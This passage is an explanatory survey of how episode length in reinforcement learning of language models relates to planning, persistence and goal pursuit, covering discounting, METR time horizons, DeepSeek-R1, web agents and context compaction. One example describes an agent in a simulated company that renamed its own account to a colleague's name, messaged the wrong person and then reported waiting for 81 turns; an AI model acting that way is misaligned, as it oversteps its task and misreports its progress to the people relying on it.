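# Training horizon in reinforcement learning of language models and persistent goal pursuit

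## Episodes, rewards and the several meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. At first they mostly scored single answers, such as a reply to a user or the solution to a maths problem. Increasingly, they score whole tasks in which the model runs commands, reads files and edits code, sometimes for hours, and they often give only one score at the end.

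The training horizon is the limit on how long an episode may run in training. Developers state it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), turns or hours. The open question is whether raising that limit makes the model plan further ahead, use its resources more carefully, set itself subgoals and keep going when something blocks it. Arguments about this easily go wrong because "horizon" has at least five meanings in the literature, and in practice a system can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another.

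### One episode, from prompt to score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in any situation. A language model closely fits this definition because it assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. Researchers choose what counts as one action. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a framework for training agents, treats everything the model writes in a single call as one action, while other set-ups treat each token as an action.

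Suppose a developer wants a model to fix a bug in a program. The prompt states the goal. The model writes some reasoning, then issues a command, such as one to open a file. The environment, in this case a computer holding the program's code, runs the command and returns text, and the cycle repeats. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalizes this cycle as a policy that samples a reasoning trace and then an action that depends on the trace, and an environment that responds only to the action. Because the environment doesn't respond to the reasoning, the reasoning can change what the model does next but brings in no new facts.

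The cycle ends when the model declares the job done, the environment signals the end, or the episode hits its cutoff. That complete attempt is an episode, and the record of it is a trajectory. In the notation of *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), a trajectory with goal $g$, observations $o$ and actions $a$ over $T$ steps is

$$\tau = \{g, (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T)\}$$

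and the reward is a function of the whole thing, $r = R(\tau)$. For the bug, $r$ might be 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. This is an outcome reward: a score for the result of the episode, with no separate marks for the steps.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tools and manages the memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish more than the model does. So when a new agent finishes longer tasks than an old one, the improvement may not come from training.

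In pretraining, by contrast, the model predicts each next token of an existing text, and the training process scores each prediction against the actual next token. A prediction has no effect on the rest of the text, so the model has no later consequences to learn from.

### How a reward changes the model

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some version of the policy gradient, a formula for how to shift the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, written $\theta$) after a batch of episodes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, give one general form that covers the common algorithms:

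$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) - b_t\big)\right]$$

$\hat{Q}$ estimates how much reward follows from taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The baseline $b_t$ is the reward one would have expected anyway, often the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update moves the weights along this direction in proportion to $\hat{Q} - b_t$, making the action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

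If one attempt in four at fixing the bug passes the tests, the baseline is 0.25. A successful attempt of sixty actions earns 1, so each action gets a weight of +0.75, including the ten that the agent wasted on the wrong file. In a failed attempt, every action gets −0.25, including the good ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that methods that rely only on outcome rewards typically spread the result evenly like this. Working out which actions deserved the reward is the problem of credit assignment.

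The formula raises and lowers the probability of actions in given situations, and it has no term for planning or wanting. If planning becomes more common under this training, it is because trajectories that contained planning scored better.

How far ahead the update looks depends on the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

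The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. When the only reward $R$ comes at the last step $T$, the return at step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action two hundred steps before the end receives about 13% of the final reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it receives less than a billionth, so training could hardly reinforce it. The effect also depends on whether the discount applies per action or per token. If sixty actions contain 30,000 tokens, a discount of 0.999 per action leaves the first action with about 94% of the reward, while the same discount per token leaves it with almost nothing.

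Language-model training mostly does not discount future rewards. Jiang and colleagues write that the discount factor is "typically set to" 1 when an automatic check supplies the reward at the end of each episode. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, defines the discount factor as strictly below 1. This is the usual textbook convention because it keeps the sum of rewards finite for a process that never stops. Language-model episodes do stop, so the sum stays finite even with a discount factor of 1.

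With $\gamma = 1$, only the end of the episode limits how late a consequence can come and still count. An action in the first minute that leads to reward in the third hour gets as much credit as the last keystroke. Consequences after the episode ends don't affect the reward unless the grader checks for them. For example, a grader that only runs today's tests gives full reward to a repair that passes them but makes next month's changes harder.

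*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training on single answers as a degenerate case, with an episode of one step and a discount of 1. Lengthening the episode while keeping the discount at 1 trains the model on rewards from further in the future, even if no one set out to train for foresight.

### Five quantities called horizon

The earlier bug might take a skilled programmer eight hours to fix and the agent twenty minutes. The figures below are invented but not unusual.

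| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | Tokens the model writes while thinking, without new information from outside | 20,000 tokens |
| Interaction horizon | Actions with an environment response that the episode allows | 200 allowed, 60 used |
| Optimisation horizon | How far ahead the rewards lie that count when training reinforces an action | From each action to the end of the episode |
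| Task-time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate | Eight hours, if the agent succeeds on half of such tasks |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the outcomes lie that the system acts to bring about | Unknown |

Each of these can change while others stay the same or move in the opposite direction. If the model is allowed more thinking before each command, it may find the bug in thirty actions instead of sixty. If each action is scored separately and immediately, the optimisation horizon drops to a single action, although the episode runs as long as before. Neither change affects the eight-hour figure, which measures how long people need for the task.

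A developer can read the optimisation horizon off the training code, but the goal horizon, in the last row, is a hypothesis about the trained system, and one successful run provides little evidence about it. The agent may be trying to get the tests to pass now, or to keep the program working well for the next year, or it may simply produce the commands that tend to follow in transcripts of this kind, without aiming at any outcome. All of these could yield the same sixty actions. A reward that arrives after twenty minutes therefore does not show whether the agent's goals end there or extend further.

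Context length and long-term memory are also confused with horizon. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory is the retention of information from one step or session to a later one. Chen and colleagues treat both as independent of the number of steps a task needs. A harness can run a long task within a short context by replacing old history with summaries, a technique called context compaction.

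### METR's task-time horizon

The task-time horizon is the meaning that most often reaches the news. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for human time, the curve has the form

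$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

and the 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which it crosses one half, $t = e^{a/b}$.

This measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs, as METR says explicitly. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial, and they look fewer things up. (The ratio in the bug example, twenty-four to one, is higher than is typical.) METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though an episode containing all of them would have a very long interaction horizon.

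METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one human work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. METR had warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks.

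The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, repeated the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new figure, a forty-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

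Increasing a horizon tenfold is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tasks also leave out some features of real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. METR's own update suggests a similar limitation in models' judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

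### The horizon a task requires and the horizon a run realises

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, regardless of who does it. The number recorded in a log can differ. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the required horizon from the realised one and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

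The main example is a log from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but its only external effects were the new account name and the message to the wrong person, and the agent completed none of the task.

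Wang and colleagues also annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models work together. The fault that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model did the annotating, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, they suggest that much of a failed run can be the aftermath of an early mistake. A model whose runs get longer after training may have learned to tackle bigger tasks, or it may be taking more steps without making progress.

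### What "more agentic" means

The waiting agent also shows why "more agentic" is too broad a description to test. The phrase covers four properties that an experimenter can measure separately.

Planning is choosing present actions for the sake of later ones. Researchers can test for it by changing what a late stage of the task requires and checking whether the early actions change too. Persistence is continuing to work towards a goal after failures or obstacles, and they can measure it by counting how many more attempts an agent makes after a command fails. Using subgoals means pursuing something because it helps to reach another goal, such as writing a test that nobody asked for in order to locate a bug. To identify a subgoal, they can check whether the agent drops it once it stops helping. Goal-directedness is the tendency of behaviour to converge on the same outcome when circumstances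 change. Researchers can test for it by blocking the usual route to that outcome and checking whether the agent finds another.

An agent can make an excellent plan and still give up at the first error message. The agent in the simulated company kept going for 81 turns but never checked whether its message had reached the right person, so counting turns alone would overstate its persistence.

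## Thinking longer versus acting longer

An episode can be long because the model thinks for a long time before answering or because it takes many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives typical lengths for both. A hard competition maths problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, written in one continuous output. An agent's episode has 10 to 100 or more turns and often contains 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

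Only actions bring in new facts. Suppose a web agent needs to know whether a certain recipe page gives a baking temperature. Call that fact $z$, the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $y$. The weights $\theta$ may hold some knowledge of the page from pretraining, but the model produces $y$ only from $x$, $\theta$ and random sampling, so

$$P(z \mid x, y, \theta) = P(z \mid x, \theta)$$

Making $y$ longer adds no evidence about the page, whereas opening the page settles the matter in one action. Thinking longer can still be very useful, because a model may need thousands of tokens to work out what the information it already has implies, as when it solves an equation.

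Actions also change the environment, sometimes permanently. A model can drop a bad line of reasoning and lose only the tokens, but after an agent deletes a file or submits an order, it has to continue from the changed environment. Zhang lists limited replay among the difficulties of training agents, since a record of the text does not restore the website or server the agent was using.

### How reasoning grew longer in DeepSeek-R1

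The standard example of growing reasoning length is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question and received rewards, calculated by simple rules, for a correct final answer in the right format. The reward did not depend on the length of the reasoning or the method used.

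Responses nevertheless grew steadily longer during training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

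*DeepSeek-R1*'s description of the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" isn't quite right, because the developers doubled the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. Response length and performance both jumped at that step. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, points out that a cap can hold length down because an attempt that runs into it gets no reward, even if the reasoning was sound. There was no parallel run with the old cap, but the timing makes the change a likely cause of the jump.

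The finished R1 model uses more thinking tokens on harder problems. On problems from 2024 maths contests, it used 8,793 on average, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and it solved 61.8% of all the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, although this used more tokens in total than R1, so R1's advantage doesn't come from the number of tokens alone. Later reasoning in a single chain can correct earlier reasoning, while separate attempts can't correct each other.

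### Whether the extra length is useful

Some of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length may be a by-product of the training formula. Its algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same question and, in its common form, divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a 1,000-token answer is penalised 0.001 per token, and a 10,000-token answer only 0.0001. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones, and may partly explain R1-Zero's growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method gave longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones.

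How much this bias matters is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its effect on GRPO as small because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a training step. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also does not divide by length, so it is uncertain whether the bias affected that run.

Longer answers are often less accurate. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted R1's solutions to 500 maths problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third- and fourth-shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Harder problems lead to longer attempts, so this does not show that thinking longer reduced accuracy. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, another reasoning model, accuracy in the longest group was only a few points below the peak.

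*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing each chain of reasoning with itself. It sampled answers at many points along the chain and found that, across six models, final accuracy was on average between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points lower than accuracy at the best point. Chance probably inflates this gap, because the calculation picks the best point after the fact, from 16 answers at each position. Still, much of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked.

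Rewarding length directly did not help either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small visual model for longer responses made them substantially longer but left accuracy about the same. DeepSeek had similar trouble with its smaller models, which became repetitive as their responses lengthened. A longer chain of thought seems to help when the model is capable enough to use it and the problem requires it.

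### More steps or more thought on the web

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) directly compared thinking longer with acting longer. Their agent used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, to operate a web browser. It could click, type, scroll, go back, search or stop with an answer. They tested it on 62 randomly chosen tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

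The agent often stopped too early. When it declared a task finished, the researchers told it to pause, check the page and think again. It could then confirm its answer or carry on. In one case it had found the right address in an address book and stopped, although the task was to change the address. After the prompt, it noticed the mistake and edited the entry.

With no re-check, the agent succeeded on 23.8% of tasks. One re-check raised this to 26.1%, and repeated re-checks raised it to at least 28%. The researchers then spent similar numbers of tokens on two ways of thinking more at each step, neither of which raised success by as much as three points. Budget forcing told the agent to wait and think further before acting, and success levelled off at around 26%. Best-of-n sampled three, five or seven possible actions and chose the most common. It helped least, although it used the most tokens.

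The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after one re-check, compared with 15% after forced thinking, and most of the changes from forced thinking only reordered subtasks. Shen and colleagues conclude that new information from the environment is more useful than thinking longer about old information.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. On 62 tasks, the rise from 23.8% to 28% is two or three more successes, though the baseline averages three runs. The methods also add tokens at different points, with forced thinking at every step and re-checks at the end, where this agent tends to go wrong. Part of the re-checks' advantage may come from catching cases where the agent stopped too early. Too many re-checks made results worse, because the agent sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

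### Training with a rising step limit

Prompting gives the agent a second chance only at the end, so the researchers next tried to train it to use more steps throughout. They used filtered behaviour cloning, which keeps only the successful trajectories and trains the model to imitate every action in them.

In the first experiments, the step limit stayed fixed during training. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped early even when the test allowed 30. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. A high limit lets an agent click around aimlessly and still succeed, so training reinforces the aimless clicks too. Early in training, the 20-step agent came to favour going back and trying random links.

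Their method, called TTI for Test-Time Interaction, starts with a low limit and raises it. A schedule of 10, 20 and then 30 steps reached 32.3% on the 62 tasks, while adding one step per round reached 29.5%. (Other projects raise limits on reasoning tokens in stages in much the same way.)

For the main experiment, they generated 128,000 practice tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark on real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. They trained a separate agent for each benchmark. A larger Gemma model decided which attempts had succeeded and agreed with WebArena's own checker 88.9% of the time. The success rates on the full benchmarks were:

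| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

TTI gained about 9 points on WebVoyager and 8 on WebArena, but not all of this comes from the longer horizon. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps already gained 3.3 and 5.5 points. A fixed limit of 30, the maximum TTI reached, left the WebVoyager agent more than 10 points worse than no training. Agents did better when they learned to do short tasks first and were allowed more steps afterwards.

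Under TTI, the agent's episodes first became shorter, then longer once the limit reached 30. At that stage the agent also went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. With a fixed limit of 10, it did both less often as training went on. The TTI agent also wrote less reasoning per step as it took more steps, although the reward had no term for shorter reasoning.

In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, it stuck with the first recipe it found and wrote that it remembered seeing one with 613 ratings. Later, it tried one recipe but couldn't close a pop-up, tried a second that gave no temperature, and returned to the list to find a third that met every condition.

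More exploration did not always improve results. Success on the recipe site rose from 25.7% without training to 57.1%, but on GitHub it fell from 54.8% to 45.2%. Each site had only about 33 tasks, so these figures are rough. On GitHub, the agent sometimes left for a search engine when the site's own filters would have sufficed. In another case, the agent submitted a project after noting that it dated from 2021, although the task required one from 2022.

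### Which kind of length rewards foresight

Training favours foresight only where looking ahead raises the score. It can do so in pure reasoning, because a bad choice of method at the start of a maths problem can waste thousands of tokens and leave the problem unsolved.

The argument that reasoning alone can teach planning relies mainly on R1-Zero. It had no tools and no environment to act in, yet it increasingly checked its results, abandoned approaches that failed and explored others. These behaviors are parts of planning, and a model that knows enough about websites or software could use them to work through the effects of an action before taking it.

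It is less clear how much of this the training taught, because R1-Zero's base model had already seen many reasoning traces in pretraining, including some answers written by other AI models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek also trained an August 2024 maths model, which predates the first reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Copying from reasoning models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the test measured correct answers, not planning.

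The opposing argument is that a model can learn foresight about the world only from consequences in an environment. Training purely on maths never tests a model's predictions about how a website behaves, so the reward can't correct its mistakes. R1-Zero's results fit this view. It scored 77.9% on AIME, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had ordinary post-training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, R1-Zero scored only slightly higher, at 43.2% against 42.0%. This is weak evidence about agents, because the models followed a fixed procedure in the test instead of choosing their own commands.

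In pure reasoning, mistakes along the way also have little effect on the reward. As long as the chain stays under the cap, an answer found after five dead ends earns as much as one found directly. This reward encourages a model to try approaches and check them at least as much as to predict which will fail.

But the same is true of much of the web. The TTI agent became better at finding things out and recovering from failure, and a back button makes most failures there easy to undo. Shen and colleagues did not vary what a late stage of the task required, which would have tested for planning. In their experiments, letting the untrained agent write out its thoughts before each action also raised success from 14.8% to 23.8%, a larger gain than from the re-checks.

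A model can therefore learn to plan within rules it already knows, as in maths, which makes the strong claim that planning needs an environment hard to defend. There is a better case that learning foresight about the world requires interaction, but a high step limit is not enough. Early actions must affect the later reward, and some mistakes must be hard to undo. If a shopping agent can cancel any order for free, training may teach it to order first and compare afterwards, but comparing first earns more reward if the agent can place only one order per episode.

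## How training episodes are lengthened

The simplest limit on an episode is a fixed cap on turns. The harness stops the run once the agent has taken that many actions, even if the agent is one step from finishing. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a run stopped this way a reward of 0, the same as for any other failure.

If a task takes at least 18 turns and the cap is 15, every attempt scores 0, so no attempt beats the group average and the model learns nothing from the task. With a cap of 20, some attempts can succeed, and training favours them over attempts that were still going at turn 20. But finishing in 18 turns earns no more than finishing in 19. The cap therefore determines which tasks a model can learn from, but does little to encourage faster completion except near the limit.

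Some developers leave cut-off runs out of the update, so that training doesn't penalise a good attempt just because it reached the length limit. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried this on a small scale for its coding model, saw no benefit, and decided to count the cut-off runs. Other groups had mixed results, and one found that leaving these runs out made the model's outputs grow longer too quickly.

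### Raising the cap on a schedule

ScalingInter-RL, a method from Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, starts with a low cap and raises it in stages, much like the rising step limit for web agents in the previous section. If $h_t$ is the cap in phase $t$, then after a set number of training steps

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$$

The reasoning is that an agent with few turns has to master simple tasks first, and can then use extra turns to explore. In preliminary experiments, starting with many turns led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and training eventually collapsed.

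The clearest example is Deep Search, an environment in which the agent answers questions using a search engine. With a cap of 10 turns, the agent improved quickly, but then its performance collapsed. With a cap of 5, it learned more steadily but levelled off. The schedule that raised the cap during training reached the highest final reward. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy learning signals, difficulty assigning credit and the reinforcement of useless habits, but the reward curves don't show which of these caused it.

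The schedule added much less than reinforcement learning itself. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.75% of the search questions before training, 34% after training without the schedule and 38.25% with it. In a text-based crafting game, the corresponding scores were 42%, 89% and 91%. On WebArena, the schedule raised success from 22% to 26%, which is two more tasks out of 50. (The text of the paper gives the lower figure as 16%, which would make the gain look much larger.)

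Xi and colleagues also argue that longer episodes encourage planning, reflection and backtracking. They illustrate this with selected trajectories, some of which are failures. In one failure, the agent had to find out who had given a brand of phone case four or five stars. It clicked and hovered over the same product image, scrolled around, and had no answer after 15 turns. The episodes are short by current standards, normally capped at 4 turns for search, 15 for websites and 20 for the other three environments.

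### Letting successful runs set the cap

A schedule of this kind keeps raising the cap whether or not the agent needs more turns. Elastic Horizon instead adjusts the cap to the length of the agent's recent successes. It stores the lengths of the last 100 successful trajectories and finds their 90th percentile, $P_{90}$, the number of turns within which nine in ten of them finished. It then adds some headroom $\Delta$ and moves the cap $K$ part of the way towards the result:

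$$K_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)K_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{clip}(P_{90} + \Delta,\ K_{\min},\ K_{\max})$$

The clip function keeps the target between 5 and 50 turns. The headroom is 10 turns, and the smoothing factor $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each update moves the cap a tenth of the way to the target. Using the 90th percentile instead of the maximum prevents one unusually long successful episode from raising the cap.

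Zhang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify. At training step 100, $P_{90}$ was 37.21 turns. If the cap was 50 at that point, the target is 47.21 and the new cap is

$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 47.21 = 49.72$$

which the algorithm rounds down to 49. Growth from a low cap is just as slow, because no success can be longer than the cap under which it happened. With a cap of 15 and a $P_{90}$ of 15, the target is 25 and the new cap is 16. With a $P_{90}$ of 14, the result is 15.9, which rounds down to 15. Implemented as printed, then, the rule raises the cap only when a fair share of successes use every available turn.

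To find how many turns to allow, the researchers trained separate models with fixed caps between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, reward rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 to about 60% with a cap of 30, counting the best of eight attempts. Caps from 30 to 60 gave similar rewards. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns, rewards were similar for caps from 20 to 50.

This may be because successful runs are often short. Half of the AppWorld successes at step 100 took 14 turns or fewer. Once the cap is well above what the tasks need, few successful episodes reach it, so raising it further hardly changes which behaviour earns reward. A developer who wants training to favour looking further ahead therefore needs longer tasks as well as a higher cap.

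Elastic Horizon reduces computation, but by less than its headline figure suggests. In the middle of training on AppWorld with a 14-billion-parameter model, it used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step than a fixed cap of 50. Later in the run, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 50% success with 28% fewer tokens in total than the fixed cap, but by the time each run peaked, the difference was about 6%.

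Its advantage in success rates is less certain. On AppWorld, the smaller model averaged 39.5% with this method, compared with 37.3% and 36.2% for two rising schedules and 31.1% for a fixed cap of 50. Repeated runs varied by two to three points, so the lead over the schedules could be noise. At its best point in training, the fixed cap nearly matched it, at 56.5% against 56.9%. With the larger model, the method had a clearer lead of ten points over the next best, but the researchers trained that model only once per method.

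The method still requires tuning. Success on AppWorld was 39.5% with 10 turns of headroom, 25.9% with 15, and 33.1% with 20. With no headroom, the cap shrank to about 7 turns because the agent could never attempt anything longer than it had already done. Even with the best settings, the cap ended at about 28 turns, slightly below the plateau, and its standard deviation over the last 50 training steps was almost 13 turns.

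### Training through context compaction

Raising the cap on turns lengthens episodes only while the history fits in the model's context. Each turn adds tool output, so a long coding task can fill the context before the agent finishes. Context compaction lets the episode continue from a summary of the history. Developers first used it mainly when running finished models, but some now include it in training so that the model learns to write summaries and work from them.

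Cursor lengthens training episodes for its model Composer 2 by having the model summarise its work, as Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a fixed number of tokens, the harness prompts the model for a summary. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from that summary and some stored information, such as the plan and the remaining tasks. One training episode can therefore consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries.

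The final reward applies to every token the model generated in this chain. If the run succeeds, training makes its actions and summaries more likely. If a summary leaves out an important error message and the run fails, training makes that summary less likely. Training can thus credit an action for a result that comes long after the record of the action has left the context.

When summaries were triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, the trained method produced half as much error from compaction as a carefully tuned summarisation prompt. Cassano and Rush don't define this error, but they presumably mean the performance lost by replacing the history. The trained method's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 for the prompt. These figures come from the company's own benchmark and were reported by the company itself.

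In one test, an early version of the model took 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. The summary restated the user's goal, listed the errors already fixed, noted that no image had appeared yet, and suggested what to investigate next.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method in more detail. They trained two open models with context budgets of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. Compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, and the model then continues with its original instructions, the summary and usually the last two turns in full. This can happen up to three times in an episode, so an episode can use up to four times the context budget.

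The method splits the trajectory into segments for training. A run with two compactions gives five segments, of which three are stretches of work and two are summaries. Each segment receives the same final reward, which depends only on whether the task was completed correctly, so summaries get no separate score for quality.

Treating the segments separately creates a timing problem. If the final reward appears at the end of every segment, a summary from early in the run looks as though it came just before success. Li and colleagues therefore scale down the credit for each token in segment $s$:

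$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

$A^{\text{loc}}$ is the credit calculated within the segment, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model generates in later segments. Although the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, early and late actions can still receive unequal credit because $\lambda$, a setting that weakens the influence of later results on earlier tokens, is slightly below 1. If $\lambda$ is $1 - 1/90{,}000$, a summary followed by 30,000 generated tokens keeps about 72% of its credit.

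The method also averages the update over tokens instead of segments, so that a run with many compactions doesn't count for more than a run with few. Without token averaging, success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 60.0%, almost back to the untrained model's level. Removing the timing correction reduced success to 63.0%.

The main comparison separates the effects of reinforcement learning, training with compacted histories, and rewarding the summaries. These are the results for the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction on in every test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks for agents.

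| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, each of the three changes added about two to three points. Two points is about four of the 200 tasks tested, and repeated evaluations varied by up to 2.4 points. But rewarding the summaries also improved the smaller model's results on both benchmarks.

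Longer episodes alone don't explain the gain. The fully trained model used fewer tool calls and compactions than the untrained model, but more of both than the model trained without compaction. Better summaries probably spared it from exploring the same files again. In a separate test, changing only the model that wrote the working agent's summaries moved success on SWE-bench Verified between 49.0% and 55.5%. These runs averaged only about one summary each, out of the three allowed.

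In CompactionRL, the model's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, but they became shorter when training did not reward them. Composer's summaries are much shorter than those from a tuned prompt. These findings don't contradict each other because they have different baselines. Cursor also penalises long runs in its reward, which may favour brevity, while CompactionRL rewards only correctness.

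A summary helps with the task only through the model's later actions, so training on the final reward can teach the model to prepare information for later use. This is relevant to whether long episodes teach foresight, but in both of these systems the harness determines when the model has to write a summary.

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the model choose when to compact its history, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts the repair. Before training, the model rarely did this, even when its instructions included rules for it. The researchers therefore had a second model correct its compaction decisions, summaries and next actions as it worked, and trained the first model to imitate 1,052 of the resulting trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for passing the task's tests.

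To update the model, the method splits each trajectory wherever a summary rewrites the context and gives every segment the same credit, regardless of its distance from the end. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% for the original model to 32.2% after imitation and 39.6% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact its context, its pass rate dropped, so compaction accounts for some of the improvement. Much of the rest may come from ordinary improvement at coding. The main comparison doesn't rule this out because it includes no model that received the same reinforcement learning without compaction.

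### What developers disclose about episode length

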